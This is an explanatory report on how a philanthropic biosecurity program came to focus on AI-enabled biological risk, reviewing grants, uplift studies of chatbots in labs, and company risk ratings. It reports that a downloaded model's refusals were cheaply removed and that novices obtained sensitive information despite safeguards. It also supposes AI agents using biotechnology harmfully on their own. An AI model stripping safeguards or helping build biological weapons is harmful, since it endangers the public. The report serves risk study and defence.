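# Open Philanthropy's shift toward AI-enabled biological risk after 2022

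## The biosecurity program before 2023, and two ways AI could add to biological risk

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a philanthropic funder based in San Francisco. Since 2015 it has supported work on biosecurity, meaning efforts to prevent dangerous disease outbreaks and limit their damage. Its main concern in the field is catastrophic biological risk, which *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023) defines as the risk of biological events large enough to severely damage civilization and possibly threaten its survival. After 2022 the program's leaders came to treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a growing source of that risk. How big a change this was depends on what the program did before and which dangers count as coming from AI.

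### The funder and its early grants

Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between their foundation, Good Ventures, and GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for outstanding giving opportunities. It became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that for most of its history the staff worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Other donors arrived late, so before 2023 the biosecurity program was spending essentially one foundation's money. Those donors gave more than $100 million in 2024 and over twice that in 2025 before Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving (2025) put the total it had directed since 2014 at more than $4 billion.

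Staff first looked at the field in 2013, when they talked to four experts and wrote a short investigation, now online as Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity*. They guessed that natural pandemics were the largest current threat and that new biotechnology could create greater threats in the medium or long term. They already expected that producing a dangerous pathogen would come to require less training. The US government had spent about $5.6 billion on civilian biosecurity in 2012, but staff found little philanthropic funding. The Sloan Foundation had wound up its $44 million program, and they knew of only one other philanthropy with a program devoted to the subject.

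In early 2015 Open Philanthropy made biosecurity its top priority among global catastrophic risks and set out to hire a specialist. It considered biological risk the most threatening on its list, "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence". AI was listed separately, out of concern about the unintended consequences of advanced systems, and the staff drew no link between the two. The job posting, *Program Officer, Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness*, offered a starting budget of $10–15 million a year. It cited the current threat from natural pathogens and the longer-run threat from synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms and their genes. Open Philanthropy hired Jaime Yassif, a former adviser at the US Department of Defense and later the first author of the definition above.

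Two institutions received the largest sums. One was the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a think tank, which got $16 million over three years in January 2017, the program's biggest grant at that point. Open Philanthropy's write-up, *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017), points to two gaps: hardly anyone in biosecurity was working explicitly on global catastrophes, and independent policy research was scarce in general. The center planned to give about a third of its money and staff time to catastrophic risks and the rest to ordinary health security. Open Philanthropy thought this reasonable because many of the systems that contain small outbreaks would also stop large ones. In September 2019 it gave the center another $20,192,755 for policy research, advocacy, work on catastrophic risks from pathogens and a program for emerging leaders in the field.

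The other large recipient was the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit that works against nuclear, biological and other weapons of mass destruction. It received $6 million in October 2017. According to Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative*, the plans included biosecurity work in China, new ideas for disease surveillance, and international norms for dual-use research, which is research that could be used for harm as well as good. NTI received another $8 million in February 2020, which Open Philanthropy said was for reducing catastrophic biological risks, enhancing biosecurity and advancing pandemic preparedness. These four grants alone total about $50 million.

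None of the stated reasons mentions AI as a threat, and neither do those for two smaller grants where one might expect it. In August 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $3.33 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that studies AI among other technologies, for a project on dual-use research in the biosciences. The funder filed other support for CSET that month under its separate AI program. In November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy gave SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, $1,420,937 to study ways to reduce risks from what its *SecureBio Biosecurity Research* calls "advanced biotechnology".

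Half of the later argument about AI already appears in the early grants, with biotechnology as the cause instead of AI. In May 2017 Open Philanthropy paid the US National Academies $452,545 to organize an international meeting on dual-use research, and explained that advances in biotechnology and wider access to it "may lower the technical barriers" to unleashing a catastrophic pandemic. By April 2018 Open Philanthropy (2018) thought engineered pathogens had more potential than natural ones to cause a global catastrophe. The move from natural to engineered threats therefore came before the shift toward AI.

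Grant pages are weak evidence of what people were thinking, because they are short and usually written by someone other than the grant's investigator. Andrew Snyder-Beattie is a better source. He has led the program for most of its life and was the investigator for the 2019 Johns Hopkins grant. Before that, he spent five years at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center concerned with threats to humanity's long-term future, first managing projects and then as Director of Research, according to Open Philanthropy's *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*. He holds an Oxford doctorate in zoology. Before he ran the program, Open Philanthropy contributed to his research costs through a £20,000 gift to the university, which Good Ventures lists among its grants.

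His interest in extinction was explicit from the start. In 2017 he and Piers Millett wrote *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, a paper on the value of preventing human extinction from biological weapons. They accepted that the probability of extinction might be extremely low. But they estimated that, if one counts the lives of future generations, reducing the risk would probably cost between ten cents and tens of dollars per year of life saved.

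In January 2022 he and Ethan Alley published a list of projects they wanted people to start. Snyder-Beattie and Alley, in *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)*, covered six areas:

- a center for early detection of unknown pathogens
- much better protective suits and masks
- medical countermeasures such as vaccines, though they were not yet ready to recommend these for large projects
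- a stronger Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons and then had a staff of four
- physical and chemical sterilization
- refuges where some people would always be in quarantine

They liked protective equipment because it works against any pathogen and an attacker cannot easily engineer a way around a physical barrier. They mentioned AI only near the end, as a competing priority. They wrote that AI might be "between 10-100x more important than biosecurity" for the very long-term future, though perhaps harder to solve.

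That passage is the clearest evidence of the program's position a year before the period in question. Its head took AI extremely seriously but left it to others to address. The program's web pages also differ on AI. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, written after COVID-19, leads with natural pandemics, adds that engineered ones "may grow in the future" and doesn't mention AI. Its successor, Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, attributes the worst future risks to "advances in biotechnology and AI". Neither page is dated, so they don't show when the wording changed.

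Some of the funder's spending on pandemics never went through this program. Good Ventures' *Sherlock Biosciences* lists under scientific research a January 2019 grant of up to $17.5 million to Sherlock Biosciences, a company developing a test to identify any human virus. Comparisons of the program's budgets before and after 2022 therefore cover only part of the funder's biosecurity work.

### Lower barriers and a higher ceiling

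AI-enabled biological risk is the part of catastrophic biological risk that arises because AI helps people make or use a biological weapon, or makes or uses one by itself. The usual way of dividing up the risk from people using AI comes from *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023). Open Philanthropy was then funding Jonas Sandbrink's doctoral research at Oxford, so it contributed in a small way to the terms it later used.

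Sandbrink's first class of systems is large language models, which are trained on text and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. He argued that they would mainly let more people do what a few experts can already do. A chatbot can gather knowledge from scattered sources, explain it to a beginner, and point out things the beginner did not know to ask about. It can also help with planning and with working out why an experiment failed, which matters because much of laboratory skill is "tacit knowledge" that nobody writes down. Sandbrink expected AI to do little for muscle memory, such as the handling of a pipette. He thought it could supply the undocumented tweaks that experienced people can describe if asked, and the kind of knowledge that normally requires several specialists working together.

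Sandbrink's main example was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried and failed to produce biological weapons even though a virologist with a doctorate led the work. By his account, one failure may have come from a basic misunderstanding, and another from an experiment that the virologist could not get to work from the available written instructions. A good AI assistant might have helped with both, though he acknowledged that the cult had other reasons for failing. He also expected AI agents and laboratory robots to do much of the work eventually. The Soviet and Iraqi programs struggled to coordinate large teams in secret, but a small group with capable agents would not need a large team. AI could also make the task look easier, so more people may try, which would raise the chance that one of them succeeds.

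The second class is biological design tools, a term Sandbrink introduced. These are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, that predict or design biological molecules or organisms. One example is RFDiffusion, which designs proteins. The concern is that these tools might let people who are already skilled make something more harmful than anything that exists now, which Sandbrink called raising the "ceiling of harm". Some biologists have hypothesized that evolution forces natural pathogens to trade deadliness against ease of spread, a constraint that a designer would not face. Sandbrink also worried that more predictable biological weapons might tempt states, which have held back from using them partly because their effects are so hard to control.

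Language models give more people today's capabilities, while design tools give new capabilities to the few people with the skill to use them. The combination is worse than either alone because it might give those new capabilities to many people. A chatbot can operate a design tool for its user and then help turn the design into something physical.

The two classes overlap. Sandbrink expected that language models trained further on biological data could become the most powerful design tools, and that design tools could lower barriers if their designs worked the first time without laboratory testing. Both classes have grown since he wrote. In 2023 the design tools he described could make proteins with relatively simple, single functions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that by 2026 models could generate genes and longer stretches of genome. It cites a count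 of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many of them in 2023–2024 as in the four years before. The distinction is still useful mainly because researchers need to study novices to learn whether a chatbot lowers barriers, and experts to learn whether a tool raises the ceiling.

Sandbrink called the risks "largely speculative" at the time. He favored synthesis screening, a safeguard that would help whichever route turned out to matter more. In synthesis screening, companies that sell made-to-order DNA check what a customer orders and who the customer is. He argued that anyone who wants to turn a digital design into a physical agent needs synthetic DNA, so the seller is a good place to stop them. Leading companies already screened orders voluntarily, and he wanted governments to make it mandatory. But screening has relied on comparing orders with the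 sequences of known threats, and design tools may produce harmful things that resemble none of them. He wanted future screening software to predict what an ordered sequence would build and compare that with known harmful structures.

### AI systems acting on their own

Both of Sandbrink's routes involve a person who wants to do harm. The program now names a third, in which an AI system causes harm without any person intending it. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) invites projects that would keep "terrorists, states, or AI agents" from acquiring powerful biological weapons. In *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity projects*, team member Chris Bakerlee (posting as cwbakerlee, 2026) lists two ways AI could raise existential risk through biology: it could lower barriers for people with bad intentions, and capable AI systems "may themselves leverage biotechnology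 in harmful ways".

This differs from the autonomous laboratory work that Sandbrink foresaw, where an agent carries out a person's plan. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little if the danger starts with the model, because there is no request to refuse. Synthesis screening would still help, because an AI system would also need to obtain DNA. The third route is closer to the funder's older worry about AI, which it listed separately in 2015, than to anything in the biosecurity program's early grants.

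### What falls outside, and a hard case

The definition excludes natural pandemics, because nobody makes them, and most laboratory accidents. In *Anticipating Biological Risk*, CSET's Steph Batalis (2024) treats accidents and deliberate misuse as separate pathways and notes that pathogens and toxins can do plenty of harm without AI. Her category of AI-enhanced threats is broader than this report's definition because it includes harm that AI enables unintentionally.

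Mirror bacteria are the most important related risk. The molecules of life come in left- and right-handed mirror-image forms, and natural organisms use only one form of each of their main building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. None exists yet, although researchers have made some of the components, according to *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*. The fear is that natural predators would not eat such bacteria and that immune systems might not recognize them. *Mirror life at the crossroads* reports that James Smith of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which organizes discussion of the danger, told a symposium in Japan that mirror life could arrive within 10 to 30 years. Much is still uncertain, but *Microbial Primer* advises against direct experiments. It recommends indirect studies instead, such as testing how ordinary bacteria cope with mirror-image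 nutrients.

Nothing in that account requires AI. Bakerlee introduces the subject with the word "separately" and gives it as an example of how well-intentioned people could cause a catastrophe.

If an AI system made mirror bacteria much easier to build, a terrorist group could use it to build them. That risk would clearly be AI-enabled, and it would combine lower barriers with a higher ceiling. If an AI agent built them to harm people, that would be the third route. But if AI helped a reputable laboratory build them years earlier, and the laboratory then let them escape, the definition would exclude the resulting catastrophe because no weapon was involved, even though AI had contributed to it.

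Despite that uncomfortable result, the narrower definition is better for judging grants, provided one reads the reasons given for each. Counting every biological danger that AI speeds up could fix the problem, but AI speeds up so much biology that the category would absorb most of the program's work and make a shift toward AI true almost by definition. Under the narrower definition, a grant to dissuade scientists from creating mirror bacteria belongs under AI only if the funder gave AI as a reason for making it. The funder's own headings are not enough to decide this, because Coefficient Giving puts the governance of mirror life and safeguards on AI models in the same category, "tech safeguards and governance".

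## The argument that AI makes a biological catastrophe more likely, and the evidence

Snyder-Beattie gave the fullest public version of the argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, which recorded it in August 2025 and published it that October. He made some of the points himself and accepted others when the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put them to him. The argument has five steps:

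1. Engineered pathogens could threaten human survival. Tens of thousands of Soviet scientists worked on biological weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, and created strains of plague that resisted 16 antibiotics. Snyder-Beattie expected 40 more years of technology to make much worse weapons possible.
2. Expertise is a main barrier to making them. By Snyder-Beattie's account, Aum Shinrikyo had about $3 million a year for chemical and biological weapons, but terrorist groups typically don't have very talented scientists.
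3. AI lowers that barrier. Wiblin suggested that a project that once took thousands of people might someday take only dozens, and Snyder-Beattie agreed that this was troubling.
4. Safeguards may not hold, above all for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Wiblin raised this too. Snyder-Beattie answered that misuse was not "a totally foregone conclusion", because an attacker still has to get hold of physical materials, and synthesis screening could stop some attackers there.
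5. Even a modest chance of this justifies hurrying. If there was "only a 10% chance" that AI would help people create biological weapons faster, he said, that was reason enough to sprint.

Snyder-Beattie offered the 10% as an illustration, not a forecast. Wiblin asked whether AI progress had set the two-and-a-half-year deadline for Snyder-Beattie's defensive plan, which covers protective equipment, buildings, detection and medical countermeasures. He answered "Possibly," and said he thought the work was feasible in that time. Hurrying is easy to defend because respirators would still be useful if AI helped attackers very little, but that also means much of the plan would be worth having without AI.

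### How large he thought the risk was

Snyder-Beattie estimated a 1% to 3% chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival within our lifetimes. He thought he was more likely to die in such a catastrophe than in a car accident. Soon afterward, he gave the same range for human extinction, a stricter outcome. He did not say how much of the risk comes from AI.

Some of it need not involve AI. He had earlier put the chance of extinction from mirror bacteria alone at 1% to 2%, and thought it might have fallen to 0.25% since scientists turned against making them. He did imagine AI helping someone make them anyway. Legitimate research might produce all the components, and an AI system might then guide a user through the remaining steps.

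He also said he didn't think AI was more than ten times as important as biology. To defend this, he compared his 1–3% with a 30% chance of extinction from AI, a figure he used for the sake of argument. The ratio is 10 at 3%, 15 at 2% and 30 at 1%, so the claim holds only at the top of his range. With a 10% risk from AI, it would hold throughout.

His fallback argument was that biology is more neglected and easier to make progress on. He counted fewer than 100 people working full-time on strategies for the worst cases. That is a reasonable argument for directing additional money to biology, but at his lowest estimate of biological risk, it has to make up for a factor of 30. The ratios of 10 to 30 fall in the lower part of the 10-to-100 range he and Alley gave in 2022. Judging by these numbers, he had become somewhat more confident in biology's relative importance, though the two statements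 measure slightly different things. The comparison also treats the two risks as separate, although an AI system that used a biological weapon against humanity would count as both.

### The 2023 papers and the missing comparison

The claim that researchers can test is that AI lowers the barrier. The first evidence to attract wide attention came from a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023), by Emily Soice and colleagues, describes how students without scientific training tested whether chatbots would help them cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had named four candidate pathogens and outlined how people make viruses from synthetic DNA. That autumn, participants at an event held by Anjali Gopal and colleagues asked two versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 how to obtain the 1918 influenza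 virus. The ordinary version mostly refused. The researchers had cheaply retrained the other version to drop its refusals, and they judged that it gave some participants nearly all the key information.

Neither exercise had a group that used only the internet, so nobody can tell whether the chatbots provided uplift, meaning better performance than people would manage with the resources they already have. *Propaganda or Science*, by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023), criticized the whole literature mainly on this ground. 1a3orn checked every citation on biological risk in a policy paper that argued against releasing powerful open models, and found that the best evidence was a set of statements by the AI company Anthropic, based on data that no outsider could see. The rest relied on one experiment without a control group. 1a3orn also objected that Open Philanthropy was funding much of this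 work.

1a3orn was right on the narrow point, and people on the other side largely conceded it. One of the researchers behind the Llama 2 exercise replied that it was never meant to show that current open models helped more than a search engine, and that the real worry was future models. A commenter on *Propaganda or Science* agreed that the papers lacked the necessary controlled experiments, but thought the essay understated the case for risk. The Llama 2 result is still evidence about safeguards, because it shows how easily someone can remove a downloaded model's refusals, however useful or useless its answers are.

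In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of the think tank RAND compared biological attack plans made with and without language models. They put 36 people into teams of three and gave them seven weeks to plan an attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Experts scored the plans for feasibility. The scores of teams with and without a model did not differ significantly in statistical terms, though they were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other.

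With so few teams, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The participants also used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help. OpenAI avoided refusals by using a research version of GPT-4 in its own larger test, also published in January 2024. The test included 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students, and half of the participants had access to the model. Access raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

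### Tests that were too easy

These results reassured some people, but writing a plan is much easier than building a working weapon. In August 2024, Luca Righetti, then a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, observed in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (Righetti 2024) that the tests of the time were too easy to show that an AI model was dangerous. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe, but one that passes might still be useless to a terrorist, so a company can always respond to a worrying result by asking for a harder test. He feared that models would match experts on every existing test by 2025 or 2026 while decision-makers still thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions.

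He proposed working backward from a test that would settle the matter. Non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with AI and half with only the internet. Each would get $50,000, three months and a garage-style laboratory, and would have to buy the equipment and learn the manual skills on their own.

A commenter asked what would follow if both groups did well. Under Righetti's design, that result would mean the danger was real but safeguards on AI models would do little to reduce it. Another commenter, who had learned to use a pipette as a high-school intern, doubted that the need for manual skill offers much protection and pointed out that an attacker could pay someone for lessons.

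In November 2024 Righetti applied the same reasoning to OpenAI's o1-preview model. OpenAI had concluded from three multiple-choice tests that the model could help experts plan an attack but could not meaningfully help a novice, because it could not replace laboratory skill. In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), Righetti asked whether each test was clearly easier than helping a novice and whether the model had clearly failed it.

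- On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, the final model scored 81%. Experts with internet access had scored about 79%.
- On a test of obscure practical knowledge about pathogens, a near-final version scored 69%, and OpenAI gave no expert score for comparison.
- On hard questions about copying and joining DNA, the model scored 39%, against 60% for experts and 20% for random guessing.

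Only the last result showed a clear gap, and those questions may be harder than some of the work an attacker would need to do. Righetti also thought a model's score on its own could understate how much the model helps a person. On another OpenAI test, novices had scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o, although GPT-4o alone may have scored close to zero. He concluded that he could not tell whether o1-preview had crossed OpenAI's line for high risk, and he doubted that OpenAI could. He disclosed that Open Philanthropy, his employer, had funded two of the three tests.

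SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in April 2025, addressed part of his complaint. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, some with photographs, and the researchers also tested experts on them. Virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions chosen to suit their specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% and did better than 94% of the virologists. This made it hard to argue that models didn't know enough. But the test still consisted of written questions, so Righetti's objection that a high score could not show that a novice would get anything to work applied in full.

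### Novices in a laboratory

The research group Active Site ran the closest thing to Righetti's proposed experiment in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Righetti, by then at the AI evaluator METR, was a senior author. The experiment cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026). The industry body Frontier Model Forum, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation funded it.

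For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, without protocols or instruction, on tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

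Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, against five (6.6%) without it. Access to AI plainly didn't give novices the skills of virologists, though it may have helped a little. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more of the AI group than the internet group. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a slight hindrance to considerable help, but probably not a transformation in what novices could do.

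The trial also had much less statistical power than planned. Its designers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but poor evidence against a moderate one.

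The trial was easier than a real attempt in other respects. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not need to obtain the materials and never had to combine the steps into one project.

People using similar models did far better on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), mostly from Scale AI and SecureBio, gave 57 novices biology problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

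Laboratory skill is the obvious explanation for the gap between fourfold and 1.4-fold, and it is the main objection to the whole argument. Hong and colleagues found some support for this objection. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual technique by watching. Scientists at SecureBio think the objection treats very different abilities as one. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that a beginner can learn pipetting and sterile technique in weeks without supervision, while diagnosing a failure that no manual covers takes years of experience. In their view, the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. The cell culture results fit this view well, since more than half of the internet group succeeded at a task the researchers had expected to be hard. But success rates in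 the other core tasks were low, and eight weeks was evidently too short for most people, which is harder to reconcile with their estimate.

SecureBio and RAND researchers offered another reason for those failures after reviewing the trial participants' conversations and notebooks, concentrating on the DNA assembly task. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report that the original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right DNA fragments, but many of them had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right fragments and a suitable method by their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. Choosing fragments takes no manual skill, so a model can do it, but the 2025 models often gave bad advice about it. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

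The 41% probably overstates how easy the laboratory part was, because people who chose correctly may have been more capable to begin with. But the reanalysis weakens the most reassuring interpretation of the trial, which is that the barrier was manual skill and would remain as models improved. If a good part of the barrier was wrong advice, that part will shrink with better models. Only a new trial with current models could show by how much.

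Even a clear laboratory result would not show how much AI raises the chance of an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold effect, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

### Frontier models in 2026

AI companies have had to make release decisions without waiting for better trials. In July 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent a "High" rating for biological capability, the first of its products to receive one. The rating is for products that could meaningfully help novices create known threats, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI applied it as a precaution and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this.

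Anthropic's judgments since then have become more worrying. The company has a lower risk category for models that could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and a higher one for models that could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic placed the model in the lower category but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same overall conclusion about Mythos 5.1 that September, again with some uncertainty.

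The measured effect on experts is already substantial. When Anthropic tested the earlier Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists' plans for a catastrophic scenario scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, although no plan was fully workable. Trained biologists also have the laboratory skills that the Active Site novices lacked, so the focus on novices may have drawn attention away from the people AI could make dangerous first.

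These are largely a company's assessments of its own products. MCNAIR reviewed the Mythos 5.1 decision, criticized its reliance on labor-intensive tests, and called for third-party evaluations.

Much now depends on safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes Fable, a public version of Mythos that blocks sensitive biology questions. Anthropic limits direct access to Mythos to vetted users, and it can also watch for misuse. In September 2026 it published five cases of scientists whose research with Claude had alarmed it, and Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, noted that the company had blocked them without any law requiring it to. None of these protections would apply to someone running an open-weight model of similar ability on their own computers. The argument about safeguards is strongest for such models, and it doesn't depend on how the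 dispute over novices is resolved.

### Biological design tools

The trials above provide little evidence about biological design tools, which Sandbrink expected to increase the maximum possible harm. A direct test would require skilled scientists to try to make something worse than existing pathogens, and no responsible institution would allow it. The argument that the tools increase this risk therefore rests on what they can do in legitimate research and on who can use them.

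Access to biological design is widening. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes language-model agents that can do some design work on their own, whereas GPT-4 could only give a user instructions. Agents also help experts by letting them try far more designs than before. Most design tools are open-source and have no guardrails, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, so a company's refusal training restricts only the chatbot that operates the tool. Someone who runs both an open-weight model and an open-source design tool faces no such check until they try to obtain the DNA.

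## How the grants changed from 2023 to 2026

Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for its biosecurity work, the projects it funded, and the amount it spent changed at different times and to different degrees. The biosecurity team did not put AI first in its public case for funding until 2026, and AI is the main focus of only one of its four current project categories. Biosecurity spending rose sharply in 2025, but it did not gain on the funder's spending on AI safety.

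### Stated reasons

In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024), gave biosecurity two sentences, covering grants to universities, think tanks and the World Health Organization, and a request for information about far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that could disinfect the air in occupied rooms. He mentioned AI and pathogens together only in a footnote to a passage on AI policy, as an example of how much grantees disagreed. One paper had found that language models could help people with little training develop new pathogens, while RAND's study of attack planning had found that the models available at the time did not increase risk.

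A year later, the biosecurity paragraph of *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) singled out mirror bacteria and again left out AI. Berger instead discussed AI-enabled biological risk as part of AI safety. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently described their models as approaching risk thresholds for helping to design biological weapons. He also described about $25 million in AI safety grants for better tests of AI agents. Governments and companies were already using some of these tests to measure whether AI could help create a pandemic.

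On March 12, 2026, Coefficient Giving's CEO praised Snyder-Beattie in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) for work on mirror bacteria and for a plan against engineered pathogens. He did not connect either to AI, though AI was the letter's main subject. On April 1, Bakerlee announced the biosecurity team's call for proposals. Coefficient Giving began the call by predicting unprecedented progress in AI and biotechnology, and warned of "new biological threats such as mirror bacteria or viruses engineered with AI tools". In the announcement, Coefficient Giving (2026) said the team wanted to spend more, and faster, because the dangers from AI and from mirror bacteria were "increasingly urgent".

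That is a direct statement that AI was influencing the budget, though mirror bacteria were also a reason. The change was less sudden than the contrast with Berger's reviews suggests. He was summarizing a dozen programs, so his leaving AI out of two sentences is weak evidence of what the biosecurity team thought. Snyder-Beattie had already told 80,000 Hours in August 2025 that his team was thinking a lot about guardrails for AI models.

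### Projects before the 2026 call

One version of Open Philanthropy's public list of recent grants includes 24 for biosecurity, and none of their titles mentions AI, DNA synthesis or mirror bacteria. The titles are dated from 2023 to 2025, and the grants total about $32 million. About half the money went to three policy groups: the Council on Strategic Risks ($6.5 million), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience ($5.1 million) and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense ($4.6 million). SecureBio received $4 million for two projects on detecting outbreaks early, and three grants for antiviral treatments totaled about $3.7 million.

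Open Philanthropy gave much less for work on physical protection. Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that works on protective equipment and air disinfection, received $50,000 in 2023 and $900,000 in 2024. The University of Pretoria received $754,525 for a study of far-UVC light.

A grant's title doesn't always show whether it funds AI work, because general support pays for whatever the recipient does. SecureBio, for example, received another $4 million in general support, and part of its work is testing AI models. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that most of the budget went to preventing catastrophes. His examples were better DNA screening, efforts to get it into regulation, and guardrails to keep AI models from revealing how to make biological weapons. Only the guardrails are specific to AI, since screening also stops people who don't use it.

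The program's most visible success in these years had little to do with AI. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, an Open Philanthropy grantee, worked with more than 30 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, on a warning about mirror bacteria published in *Science* in December 2024 with a 300-page technical report. By August 2025, the program was supporting discussions about where research should stop. Snyder-Beattie thought most mirror-image proteins would be fine to make, but that a mirror ribosome, the machine that builds a cell's proteins, might be too close to a mirror bacterium. He cited an estimate that making a mirror bacterium would cost about $500 million, more than 150 times what Aum Shinrikyo spent on chemical and biological weapons in a year. He worried that AI would lower that barrier in later decades. But the immediate aim was to persuade well-meaning scientists, so this work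 does not count as a response to AI-enabled risk under the definition used here.

### The four pillars

In October 2025 Snyder-Beattie published a plan for surviving a biological catastrophe if prevention failed. Its four pillars are protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out, early detection, and medical countermeasures such as drugs and vaccines. The first three would keep people alive and essential industries running until the countermeasures were ready. He thought those three might be feasible by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

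| Pillar | Goal | Snyder-Beattie's cost estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | Most of the world's critical workers can get a good respirator within 24 hours | Under $500 million for 30 million respirators in the US |
| Hardened buildings | Randomly chosen people can retrofit a building within two weeks to keep out 99.9% to 99.999% of pathogens in the environment | Perhaps $5–10 million a year |
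| Detection | The world recognizes any new pathogen at least a month before most people have caught it | Under about $100 million a year |
| Medical countermeasures | Scientists can create them quickly once they have identified the threat | None given |

The respirator estimate depends on a fall in prices. He recommends elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber-like masks that work for six months without new filters. At his price range of $20 to $80 each, 30 million would cost $600 million to $2.4 billion. The price would have to drop below $17 to meet his estimate. He thought a dedicated effort could lower the price substantially, since some overseas manufacturers claim to make such masks for under $5.

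The detection goal is to notice a pathogen when about 0.1% of people have caught it. If infections double every three days, half the population would have caught it nine doublings, or 27 days, later.

All of this would help against a pathogen designed with AI, because any pathogen must enter the body to do harm, and the lungs are the hardest entrance to protect. A virus redesigned with AI might evade existing vaccines, but it would still have to travel in particles that a filter can catch. Snyder-Beattie's respirator lets in about 1 particle in 100. It also filters the air its wearer breathes out, so if two people both wear one, about 1 particle in 10,000 gets from one to the other, which he believed would stop even measles.

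Defenses against particular pathogens are at a severe disadvantage by comparison. After the September 11 attacks, the US spent over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine. A scientist later synthesized horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, for about $100,000. Snyder-Beattie put the cost ratio at 10,000 to 1 in the attacker's favor. If AI multiplies the number of possible weapons, a defender who prepares for them one at a time falls further behind.

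Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that general defenses could make biological weapons less appealing to future AI systems, because an attack would be less likely to work.

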